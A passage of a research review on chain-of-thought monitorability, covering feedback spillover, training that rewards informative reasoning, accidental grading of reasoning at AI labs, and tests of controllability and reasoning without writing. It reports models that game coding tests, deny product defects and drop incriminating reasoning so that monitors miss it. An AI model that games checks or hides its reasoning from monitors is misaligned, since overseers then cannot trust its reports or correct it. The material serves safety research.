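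Other models also have trouble reading such text, so human expectations can't be the only cause. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain an illegible passage, it replied only that it was confused. The small models in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* couldn't explain their own illegible text either, and mostly restated the solution. That suggests the tokens had no meaning, but doesn't prove it, because a model can fail to explain something it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, misdescribed an addition method it demonstrably used.

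## Rewarding the chain of thought for how it reads

Developers who want readable reasoning could reward it directly, but a grader that reads the chain of thought sees only the text and usually can't tell whether it matches what the model did. The model's score can rise because its behavior improved and the chain of thought reflects that, or because the description changed while the behavior stayed the same.

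Suppose a coding model can pass a set of tests honestly in 20% of attempts, or every time by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Passing earns a reward of 1, and a grader subtracts 0.5 if the chain of thought mentions the flaw. Honest attempts earn 0.2 on average, attempts that exploit the flaw and mention it earn 0.5, and attempts that exploit it without mentioning it earn 1. RL will favour exploiting the flaw without mentioning it, so the chain of thought will look better but be less faithful. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" can make them disappear from the text while much of the bad behaviour remains.

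But if the model can't exploit the flaw without writing out how, a penalty above 0.8 would make honest attempts its best option.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* gives a more general way to predict the damage. It splits the reward into a part for the final output and a part for the chain of thought, and classifies the two before training as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. In the coding example they conflict, because the easiest way to pass the tests involves a plan that the grader penalises. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is closer to orthogonal, since a model can describe almost any plan in English.

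### How a reward for the answer reaches the reasoning

OpenAI proposed avoiding the problem by penalising only bad outputs, using graders that never see the chain of thought. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this can still change what the model writes in its reasoning. They call this effect feedback spillover and first showed it in toy tasks in *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*.

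The update rule for RL shows how it happens. For a prompt x, a chain of thought z and a final output o,

∇J = E[ r(x, o) · ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(o | x, z) ) ].

The reward r depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms. The first term makes a chain of thought more likely if well-scored outputs tend to follow it. Suppose a model's final answer mentions a hint 60% of the time when its chain of thought does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If every answer is correct and gets a reward of 1, minus 1 for mentioning the hint, then chains of thought that mention the hint average 0.4 and the rest average 0.9. Training therefore makes the model less likely to mention the hint in its chain of thought, even though nobody scored the chain of thought. Drori and colleagues call this conditional spillover.

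Selecting outputs has the same effect. If developers keep only the outputs whose answers don't mention the hint, the share of chains of thought that do mention it falls from 50% to 31%. If they then fine-tune the model on those outputs and repeat the process, the share falls to 8% after three rounds, assuming the model reproduces its training data exactly.

The second route is parametric spillover. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the answer, so training a model to leave something out of one may lead it to leave that out of the other.

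Each route has its own remedy. "Reward targeting" removes the part of the update that reinforces chains of thought for leading to acceptable-looking outputs. "Mind and face", an idea from the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so the two share no weights. Separating the models doesn't stop conditional spillover on its own, because the first model can still earn reward by writing reasoning that steers the second towards acceptable answers.

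### Three tests of spillover

Drori and colleagues tested both remedies with small Qwen models, averaging results over ten runs for each condition. The reward combined a score for completing the task with a penalty for some property of the output.

| Task | What the penalty targeted | Effect on the chain of thought | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that is stored in the script that checks it | Mentioning the script | Fewer mentions, though the model nearly always submitted the right answer | Spillover disappeared and the reward stayed high |
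| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Writing the derivative in fully expanded form | The expanded form vanished | Most of it came back, with the same reward |
| Answer a question with the help of a hint | Mentioning the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions stayed about as common as without a penalty, but the reward was close to zero |

In the first and third tasks, the researchers randomised the correct answer, so a model that reliably got it right must have read the script or used the hint. If its chain of thought mentioned neither, it left out the source of the answer.

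In the polynomial task, a model can differentiate (x − 1)²(x + 2)² by writing out 4x³ + 6x² − 6x − 4 and then factoring it, or by using the product rule to reach 2(x − 1)(x + 2)(2x + 1) without ever writing the expanded form. A commenter pointed out that the penalty targeted writing the expanded form, so a model that leaves it out hasn't hidden it. The researchers agreed that this task shows a penalty on outputs changing how a model reasons, not a model concealing its reasoning.

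Drori and colleagues say in their abstract that the remedies improve the combination of monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training, but their results support this in only two of the three tasks. On the hint questions, each remedy lowered the reward even when used alone.

The tasks made spillover likely because the model lost reward for mentioning something it had to do but didn't need to write down. Many ordinary rewards create a milder version of this situation, for example by favouring answers that sound confident when the model is unsure. Drori and colleagues say they didn't have to search for settings that produced spillover. They recommend that developers test their own safety training for it, but their experiments don't show how large the effect is in a commercial model.

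### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take the opposite approach and train the chain of thought on purpose. They reward it for containing information about the output that follows, whatever that output is. They measure this with mutual information,

I(O; Z | X) = E[ log( π(o | x, z) / π(o | x) ) ],

where π(o | x) is the output's probability averaged over all the chains of thought the model might write for that prompt.

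Suppose a model approves a particular loan application in half of its attempts and rejects it in the other half. If it always writes "I will consider this carefully" first, the text doesn't help predict the decision, and the mutual information between the two is log(0.5/0.5), or zero. If the model writes one chain of thought before every approval and another before every rejection, the mutual information is log(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two equally likely outcomes. If each chain of thought predicts the decision correctly only 80% of the time, the mutual information falls to 0.19 nats.

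During training, the model makes n attempts at each prompt, and the program checks how likely each output would have been after every one of the n chains of thought. Attempt i earns

r = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Take four attempts and a one-token output that has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. A vague text that would suit any of the outputs earns nothing. Within each group of attempts, the most informative quarter all get the same reward, which directs training towards the less informative ones.

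This formula doesn't require the text to be readable. If "marinade" always came before approval and "vantage" before rejection, the mutual information would also be 0.69. In an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), members of the same team describe mutual information as necessary but not sufficient for monitorability.

To discourage private codes, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the model can change the output that follows a given chain of thought. They measure the change with the χ² divergence from the starting model π₀,

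χ² = Σₒ ( π(o | x, z) − π₀(o | x, z) )² / π₀(o | x, z).

Suppose the starting model approves the loan 50% of the time after reading "marinade" and the new model approves it 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.64, which exceeds the limits of 0.4 and 0.5 used in several experiments. Writing "the income is too low" before a rejection adds no divergence, because the starting model already tends to reject after such a sentence. But if the starting model already had a private code, the same limit would help to preserve it.

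Unlike the prover-verifier game, the method uses neither correct answers nor feedback from a reader, so the model cannot learn a particular reader's weaknesses.

### Repairing three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on models whose chains of thought other training had made less informative.

One model was GPT-OSS-120B after 200 steps of training to answer correctly in fewer words. This training had cut the median length of its chains of thought on graduate-level science questions from 681 tokens to 230. A grading model scored the chains of thought for legibility and coverage on the 0-to-4 scales of Emmons and colleagues, and the team combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product.

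| Test | Score before and after shortening | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: original, shortened, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79, 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4%, 44.3%, 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 3.96, 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6%, 75.5%, 76.7% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.87, 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9%, 58.8%, 64.2% |

The repair recovered part of the loss, kept most of the savings and slightly improved accuracy, though the scores had not fallen far to begin with. Recovering 56.3% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond would bring the score to about 3.66, but a table in the paper's appendix gives 3.465 for what appears to be the same setting, perhaps because the two figures come from separate rounds of grading. The gap between them is slightly larger than the improvement in score, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

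The second model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, had learned in earlier training to pass the visible tests for short Python programs while writing harmless-looking reasoning. In 86.3% of its attempts, the program passed those tests but failed hidden ones, and a monitor model that read the chain of thought detected only 1.4% of these cases. After the repair, such programs made up 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor detected 37.4% of them. Fully correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6% of attempts.

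This last result is surprising because the method never rewarded correct code. To find the cause, Anwar and colleagues gave the repaired model's chains of thought to the unrepaired model and had it write the programs. It solved 47.6% of the problems, almost as many as the repaired model (48.2%). The improvement therefore came from the new reasoning, which the unrepaired model could already turn into working code. Without the χ² limit, the reader flagged more of the bad programs (54.5%) but also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the others, compared with 3.9% with the limit.

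The third model, another copy of GPT-OSS-120B, was trained on synthetic documents about hiding product defects from customers and about software that monitors reasoning. It learned to deny defects, and its reasoning about doing so became less clear, although the documents contained no examples of unclear reasoning. The repair cut denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases where a defect existed, and the share of denials that a reader detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Repair without the χ² limit eliminated denials, which suggests that the limit can preserve bad behavior by keeping the model close to how it behaved before.

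### Results on ordinary models

The method also made undamaged models somewhat more predictable. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests. They then asked two other models to read part of its reasoning and predict whether the reply would be safe. Balanced accuracy, the average of a reader's accuracy on safe and unsafe replies, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. For one reader on the HarmBench set, it rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. A simple classifier using the model's activations also improved. It was more accurate than either reader before and after training, so some information about the coming reply was evidently still easier to find in the activations than in the text.

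There is less evidence that the answers came to depend more on the reasoning. The team looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. On questions of everyday ethics, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 15% to 18%, and from 24% to 32% when the prompt hinted at an answer. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The chains of thought also became about twice as long, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage. Relative to length, the passages became rarer.

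All three repairs were made to models that researchers had deliberately degraded. Anwar and colleagues note that it is still unknown whether the method helps with failures that arise naturally in stronger models, and whether its benefits persist after further training.

### What developers say about training the chain of thought

In a joint paper, Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups do not recommend banning supervision of the chain of thought. They think such supervision might make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. If it greatly improved a model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only slightly, they say, a developer might reasonably accept the reduction. They want companies to measure monitorability during training and, if it falls, consider returning to an earlier version of the model.

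Korbak and colleagues also describe pressures that a simple ban would not prevent. If people see the chain of thought while rating answers, their ratings can teach a reward model to favour answers that follow pleasant-looking reasoning. If developers use the chain of thought to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the remaining flaws will tend to be those that models exploit without mentioning them. They make no recommendation about showing the chain of thought to users, because complaints about its contents could push companies to make it look safe.

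OpenAI has taken a firmer position. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* refers to an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, also from OpenAI, explains that under this policy RL teaches a model that its chain of thought is private and that it can think anything there without punishment, so it has no reason to censor itself. The drawback is that OpenAI gives up a direct way to correct odd language or bad reasoning.

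Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) says the company doesn't generally train models in ways that directly reward reasoning for appearing a certain way. It names two exceptions for that model. Some example responses for supervised fine-tuning came from earlier models, and Anthropic had filtered these responses with tools that had access to the chain of thought. A technical error also gave the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes, all of them in computer use, office work and some science and engineering tasks.

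### Accidental exposure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collects several such incidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It has also reviewed a similar error at OpenAI.

| Model | Share of RL episodes in which a grader or reward code could see the chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (a separate, earlier error) | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training |
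| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The error behind the Mythos Preview figure also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Opus 4.7 figure comes from the discussion of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*. The figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from a news item on the trading platform Webull. That item also reports that Anthropic aims to bring exposure below 0.1%.

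Showing the chain of thought to a grader matters only if it changes the reward. One commenter on the Redwood post argued that it wouldn't in Anthropic's case, because a program that checks whether an office task is complete doesn't use the model's reasoning. Others replied that a reward model judging the whole attempt could easily give a lower score if the model stated an intention to cheat. Anthropic's report partly supports this reply, because it says preference models received the chain of thought in some cases. It also says the company doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

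Anthropic has evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't using a hidden code. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems didn't lower its accuracy, as was also true of the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company concludes that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the text, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it. But Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and a paraphrase test can't detect what the model leaves out.

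OpenAI investigated the effects of accidentally grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the measure unaffected.

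The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the error had raised. To explain the rest, the reviewer described a hypothetical model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, where the grader penalizes it. The model could learn to stop mentioning it. Those cases would make up only about 15 in every million attempts, too few for either test to detect the change. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at about 3%, and suggested that spillover from rewards on outputs, or imitation of earlier models, may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

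### Why Claude's reasoning reads so clearly

Claude's chains of thought mostly read like ordinary, friendly English, without the strange vocabulary of OpenAI's o3. Researchers disagree about whether RL normally produces chains of thought like these or whether Claude's training put pressure on how they read.

The best evidence of pressure on how the chain of thought reads comes from Anthropic. According to a footnote in its Mythos Preview report, early in training the model imitated transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had imitated still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A preference for clean-looking text could therefore persist across model generations after Anthropic stopped rewarding it.

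Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that another cause is spillover, in which training Claude's output to look good also shapes its reasoning. He says this happens because Claude doesn't separate its thinking from its output very strongly and sometimes does its thinking in the output. He guesses that spillover affected Claude more than the accidental exposures did. Other researchers note that Claude's reasoning rarely has the clipped style one would expect from pressure to be brief.

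Sceptics argue that clear reasoning needs no special explanation, since pretraining already favours ordinary language and DeepSeek-R1's output is fluent when a good provider hosts it. On this view, o3 may be the unusual case, because its extreme repetition mostly appeared after safety training. If capable models can reason without such text, it is more likely to be an accident of one company's training than something RL tends to produce.

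R1 is a weak example for the sceptics, because DeepSeek deliberately trained it to be readable. Claude's high ability doesn't show that Anthropic put no pressure on it to be readable, since a model can be both capable and readable if training favours both. But o3 doesn't show what RL does by default either, because safety training also affected it.

The disagreement comes partly from treating legibility and openness as one property. Greenblatt complains that Claude puts less of its reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, which could be true however clear those words are. Redwood credits OpenAI with models, such as o3, that readily state an intention to misbehave. A reader might therefore learn more about a model's plans from o3's awkward text than from a polished chain of thought that leaves them out.

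Anthropic could separate the causes by training copies of one base model, some first on earlier Claude transcripts and others first on newly written human examples. All the copies would then train on the same RL tasks, with only half of each group rewarded for the style of the final answer. If the copies that had neither the Claude transcripts nor the style reward still wrote clear English and mentioned just as much, the sceptics would be right about Claude.

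## Reasoning that models no longer write down

Suppose someone asks a model how many seconds there are in a leap year, and its chain of thought reads, "I need the number of seconds in a leap year. That is 31,622,400." The text is clear and correct, and it contains no false claim about how the model got the number, but it doesn't show whether the model multiplied 366 by 86,400 internally or had memorized the answer from its training data. On the scales that Emmons and colleagues use, it would score well for legibility and badly for coverage. Readers can tell they are missing something when a page is full of "marinade", but a clear text gives them no sign that reasoning was left out.

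Researchers track two abilities that make these omissions easier. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. CoT controllability is how often a model succeeds in following instructions to change the form or content of its chain of thought, such as solving a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome". Researchers treat both as rough proxies for monitorability because they indicate how much a model could leave out and still get the answer right, though they don't prove that it leaves anything out in ordinary use.

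### Testing what a reader can find out

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reports OpenAI's broadest set of tests of whether a second model, the monitor, can tell what a model is doing from its output. The tests are of three kinds.

- **Intervention tests** change the prompt, for instance by adding a patient's own opinion to a set of case notes. The monitor has to work out whether the change affected the answer.
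- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. In one, a muon travels 1,000 metres in a lifetime of two millionths of a second. Simple division gives a speed faster than light, so a correct solution has to use relativity. Experts listed the acceptable routes, and the monitor checks whether the text shows one of them.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but the program passes its tests, the model must have subverted the tests, and the monitor looks for evidence of that decision.

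The score, g-mean², multiplies the monitor's success rate on true cases by its success rate on the others, as Xiong and colleagues' measure does. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random gets 0.25.

Guan and colleagues rejected the more common F1 score because it depends on how often the behaviour occurs. If a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cases with the behaviour and 99% of cases without it, its F1 is 0.99 when half the cases have the behaviour but 0.66 when only 1% do. Its g-mean² is 0.98 either way. RL can change how often a model misbehaves, so F1 could fall during training even if the chain of thought stayed just as informative.

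The intervention tests score the monitor's sensitivity leniently. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 85 times the model picks that option with the hint present, or 71%, and a monitor that flags 71% of those answers gets the maximum sensitivity score. But if the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise answers as it would without one, the hint accounts for 94% of those answers. The monitor could then miss a quarter of the answers caused by the hint and still get the maximum score.

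Wording affects these scores only if it stops the monitor from finding the relevant fact, so a chain of thought full of odd words can still score well. One that skips the relevant step will score badly even if it is fluent.

### What happened with length and RL

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A monitor given only the chain of thought also did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answer. Among the models tested on tasks without tools, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 did well for the length of their reasoning, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting text from other OpenAI models.

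The team followed early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max through RL training. Monitorability rose at first, then stayed fairly steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex Max run. The scores mostly rose and fell with the number of reasoning tokens. For o3, scores fell on three of the simpler tests. On two of them, this was probably just because the model had started writing less. On the third, the change to the prompt had almost stopped affecting the model's behaviour, so the score was mostly noise. The team's *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) added a filter for such cases.

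Guan and colleagues concluded that RL doesn't materially reduce monitorability at the current scale, but cautioned that they had studied only two runs. They still expected length penalties to encourage models to leave out anything not needed for the answer.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict. The model responded mainly by writing much less. Later, its chains of thought stopped getting shorter but became even less informative, and some were just a single filler word, such as "Weasel". Leaving out its reasoning was apparently easier for the model to learn than hiding it in a code.

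### Using a smaller model that reasons for longer

Guan and colleagues also found that developers could often replace a large model at a low reasoning setting with a smaller model at a higher setting and get about the same performance with a more monitorable chain of thought.

A larger model can usually do more reasoning while computing a single token. A smaller one has to break the same problem into more steps and write down the intermediate results it needs later. For example, a larger model might identify immediately that a program fails on an empty list, while a smaller one has to trace the program line by line. A reader can then see from the text how the smaller model found the bug, but not how the larger one did.

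The extra writing costs money and takes time. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses. If a model with 200 billion weights needs 1,000 tokens and one with 50 billion needs 6,000, the smaller model uses 1.5 times as much computation. It also has to write six times as many tokens one after another, so the user may wait longer. The Russian business outlet Инк points out that this matters to companies handling millions of requests.

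The team calls the loss from making this switch a "monitorability tax". The legibility tax in the prover-verifier experiments was a loss of accuracy, whereas this tax can be mostly extra computation, although there may be a small loss of ability too. The switch works only for tasks that the smaller model can do, so it can't help with the hardest problems that the largest model solves.

Developers can also ask the model follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning the model writes in response. This substantially improved monitorability in many of the tests. An explanation written afterwards can be a confabulation, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 was, but it can still help a monitor guess correctly what happened.

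### Telling a model how to reason

In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published a study of whether models can shape their reasoning on request. Their test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

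Models were very bad at following instructions about how to write their chain of thought, and often noticed that they were failing. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, when told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, remarked on the mistake, then used it four more times. Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time in the chain of thought, but between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time when the instruction applied to the final output. They could evidently understand such instructions, but couldn't follow them reliably while reasoning.

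Published accounts disagree about the highest score. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models, while The Decoder reports 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists that Claude model among the 13 in the study but gives 15.4% as the maximum. Age doesn't satisfactorily explain why OpenAI's range for "current" models would leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025. The 0.1% at the bottom of that range is the score of DeepSeek-R1, which is slightly older.

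Larger open models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and more RL reduced it. When researchers trained OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, an open 7-billion-parameter model, to solve math problems, its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten.

Length alone could produce a drop that large. If a model has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule in each sentence, it has a 67% chance of getting through 40 sentences without a mistake, but only a 1.8% chance of getting through 400. Training that makes a model reason for longer can therefore lower its score even if the model is as likely to follow the rule in each sentence as before.

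### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had far more control. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from the model's system card for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of them, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Comparing chains of similar length removes much of the effect of length, but the comparison is still imperfect because a stronger model may need 1,000 tokens only for harder problems. The table converts the reported scores into a rate of mistakes per sentence, assuming that 1,000 tokens contain 50 sentences and that mistakes are independent. The values in the last three columns are calculated rather than measured.

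| Model | Reported success at about 1,000 tokens | Implied mistakes per sentence | Implied success at 200 tokens | Implied success at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 7.8% | 44% | Almost 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 3.6% | 69% | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1.0% | 91% | 8% |

Mistakes probably aren't independent, since a model that misreads an instruction will break it throughout. But the calculation shows how the two proxies can reinforce each other. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down needs fewer tokens, and a shorter chain of thought is easier to control from beginning to end.

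Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that Astra can also do much more without writing than earlier models could. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without written reasoning Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes. When AISI gave an earlier estimate for Astra's system card, it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the result too high.

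*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same institute, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, as expected from the calculation above. Because the tests relied on explicit instructions, they don't show how often a model would leave the content out on its own.

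### What affects the two proxies

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). They found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, while RL and model-generated data can increase models' ability to control what they write in their chains of thought. They expect models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable.

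They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a document probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The product of these is 0.04, and its cube root, 0.34, is the typical probability the model gave to a correct token. The perplexity is 1/0.34, or 2.9. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on real text, because writers aren't fully predictable.

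OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models, tested on the company's own code. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, those are perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The change applies to every token, so in a passage of 100 tokens, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the actual text about 10 billion times as likely.

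Lower perplexity should improve no-CoT capability because much human writing gives results without the steps that led to them. Suppose a document states that a leap year has 31,622,400 seconds without showing the multiplication. During pretraining, the model can't write out the steps before predicting the number, because its target is the next token in the document. If it can only guess among a thousand equally plausible totals, its loss on the number is about 6.9 nats. If it can do the multiplication in its activations, the loss is close to zero. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for doing calculations that the writer left out.

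OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. Perplexity therefore measures how well a model predicts text without a chain of thought, so some connection with what the model can do without one is almost guaranteed.

The strength of that connection is less certain, because companies improve many things between one model and the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, raises this problem for mathematics in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, asking how much of the correlation is just everything improving over time. He also points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve quickly with GPT-5.3. A large jump in no-CoT capability in 2026 fits that timing. A better test would be to train copies of one model that differ only in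 how long they are pretrained.

### Architecture and the reports about Astra

A model can also do more work without writing it down if it takes more steps in a row for each token. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, while a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, repeats some or all of its layers. If a 96-layer model ran all its layers twice, it could take 192 steps in a row before writing the next token.

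Two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that the model uses this design, which could make some or all of its reasoning invisible. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is still less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. If so, looping can have added only a limited number of steps, though these could still matter for problems that previously needed just a few more steps than the model could take.

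Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, argues that looping isn't why Astra writes shorter chains of thought. He thinks a more capable model needs less written reasoning because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He compares two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol. Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

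His explanation is plausible for the length of the reasoning, but fewer mistakes wouldn't explain why Astra follows instructions about its reasoning much more often than Sol does in chains of similar length. The comparison with Sol also doesn't show that shorter reasoning is harmless. Guan and colleagues found that shorter chains of thought are generally harder to monitor, whether or not anyone complains about them.

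### Why the two RL results differ

The March study found that RL reduced controllability, while the November study found that RL can increase it. Both can be true because RL strengthens whatever behavior correlates with high reward, and the reward depends on the tasks.

The OLMo model in March trained only on mathematics. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the chain of thought is in lowercase, so nothing in training preserved the model's tendency to follow such instructions. If the model also learned to write longer chains of thought, it had more opportunities to break one of these instructions in each.

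Commercial models train on a much wider range of tasks, many of which reward following detailed instructions in the final answer. The same weights produce the chain of thought, so this training could also make models follow instructions about their reasoning, much as a penalty on outputs changed the reasoning in Drori and colleagues' experiments. This is the most likely reason for the difference, but testing it would require training the same model on mathematics with and without instruction-following tasks. Direct training can have this effect, since METR (2026) found that fine-tuning on instructions about reasoning raised controllability by 5.9% on average.

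Model-generated data could have a similar effect. If earlier models wrote reasoning that followed instructions about its form, a model that imitates this text will learn to follow such instructions too, even if its own RL never rewards it for doing so. The habit would remain after the original reward was removed, like the clean-looking reasoning that Anthropic's models may have inherited from their predecessors.

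Greater control over written reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor in practice. Инк reports that models with higher controllability were no better at avoiding monitors in separate tests. The ability to reason without a written chain of thought may matter more, because a model that doesn't need to write a step may leave it out without intending to or being told to.

### The case for publishing perplexity

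In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (5 December 2026), the pseudonymous writer draganover argued that every frontier company should publish its base models' perplexities alongside their no-CoT time horizons. A time horizon is how long humans take to do the hardest problems a model can do. AISI's figure for Astra, for example, is 40 minutes. Draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently more capable without CoT, and says OpenAI has already published this relationship for its own models.

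Publishing perplexity and time horizon together would be more useful than publishing either alone. An outsider can't judge from a perplexity of 2.1 how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten, but can get some idea from a time horizon. If two models had the same perplexity but very different time horizons, researchers would know to look for another cause of the difference, such as the architecture.

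Companies would first have to make their figures comparable, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and its model averages 0.95. The second model's loss is higher per token but lower in total (190 versus 200), so it predicts the passage better. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes would solve this problem. Microsoft avoided it by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

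OpenAI wants companies to go further and agree not to train models past a certain perplexity until they have met a stated goal, such as finding a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to gain new abilities, and current auditing methods to decline further, at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

### What this does to the 2022 expectation

Roger's 2022 argument that pretraining keeps a model's reasoning readable has partly held up. Pretraining strongly biases models toward writing as people do, and the later studies contain no evidence that lower perplexity makes their wording stranger.

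But he also expected models without a chain of thought to remain very bad at tasks that people can't do by intuition, even after a lot of training. A strong student who spends 40 minutes on a problem isn't solving it by intuition, so his prediction was wrong unless Astra had already seen many of the test problems. The commenter who gave the answer sheet example was closer to the truth.

Astra is not a clean test of pretraining, because it has also been through RL. Roger also limited his main claim to models of roughly human ability. The limit he described on the number of steps per token still applies, so a model will still have to write down some of its reasoning if the problem is long enough, though the problem now has to be longer than before.

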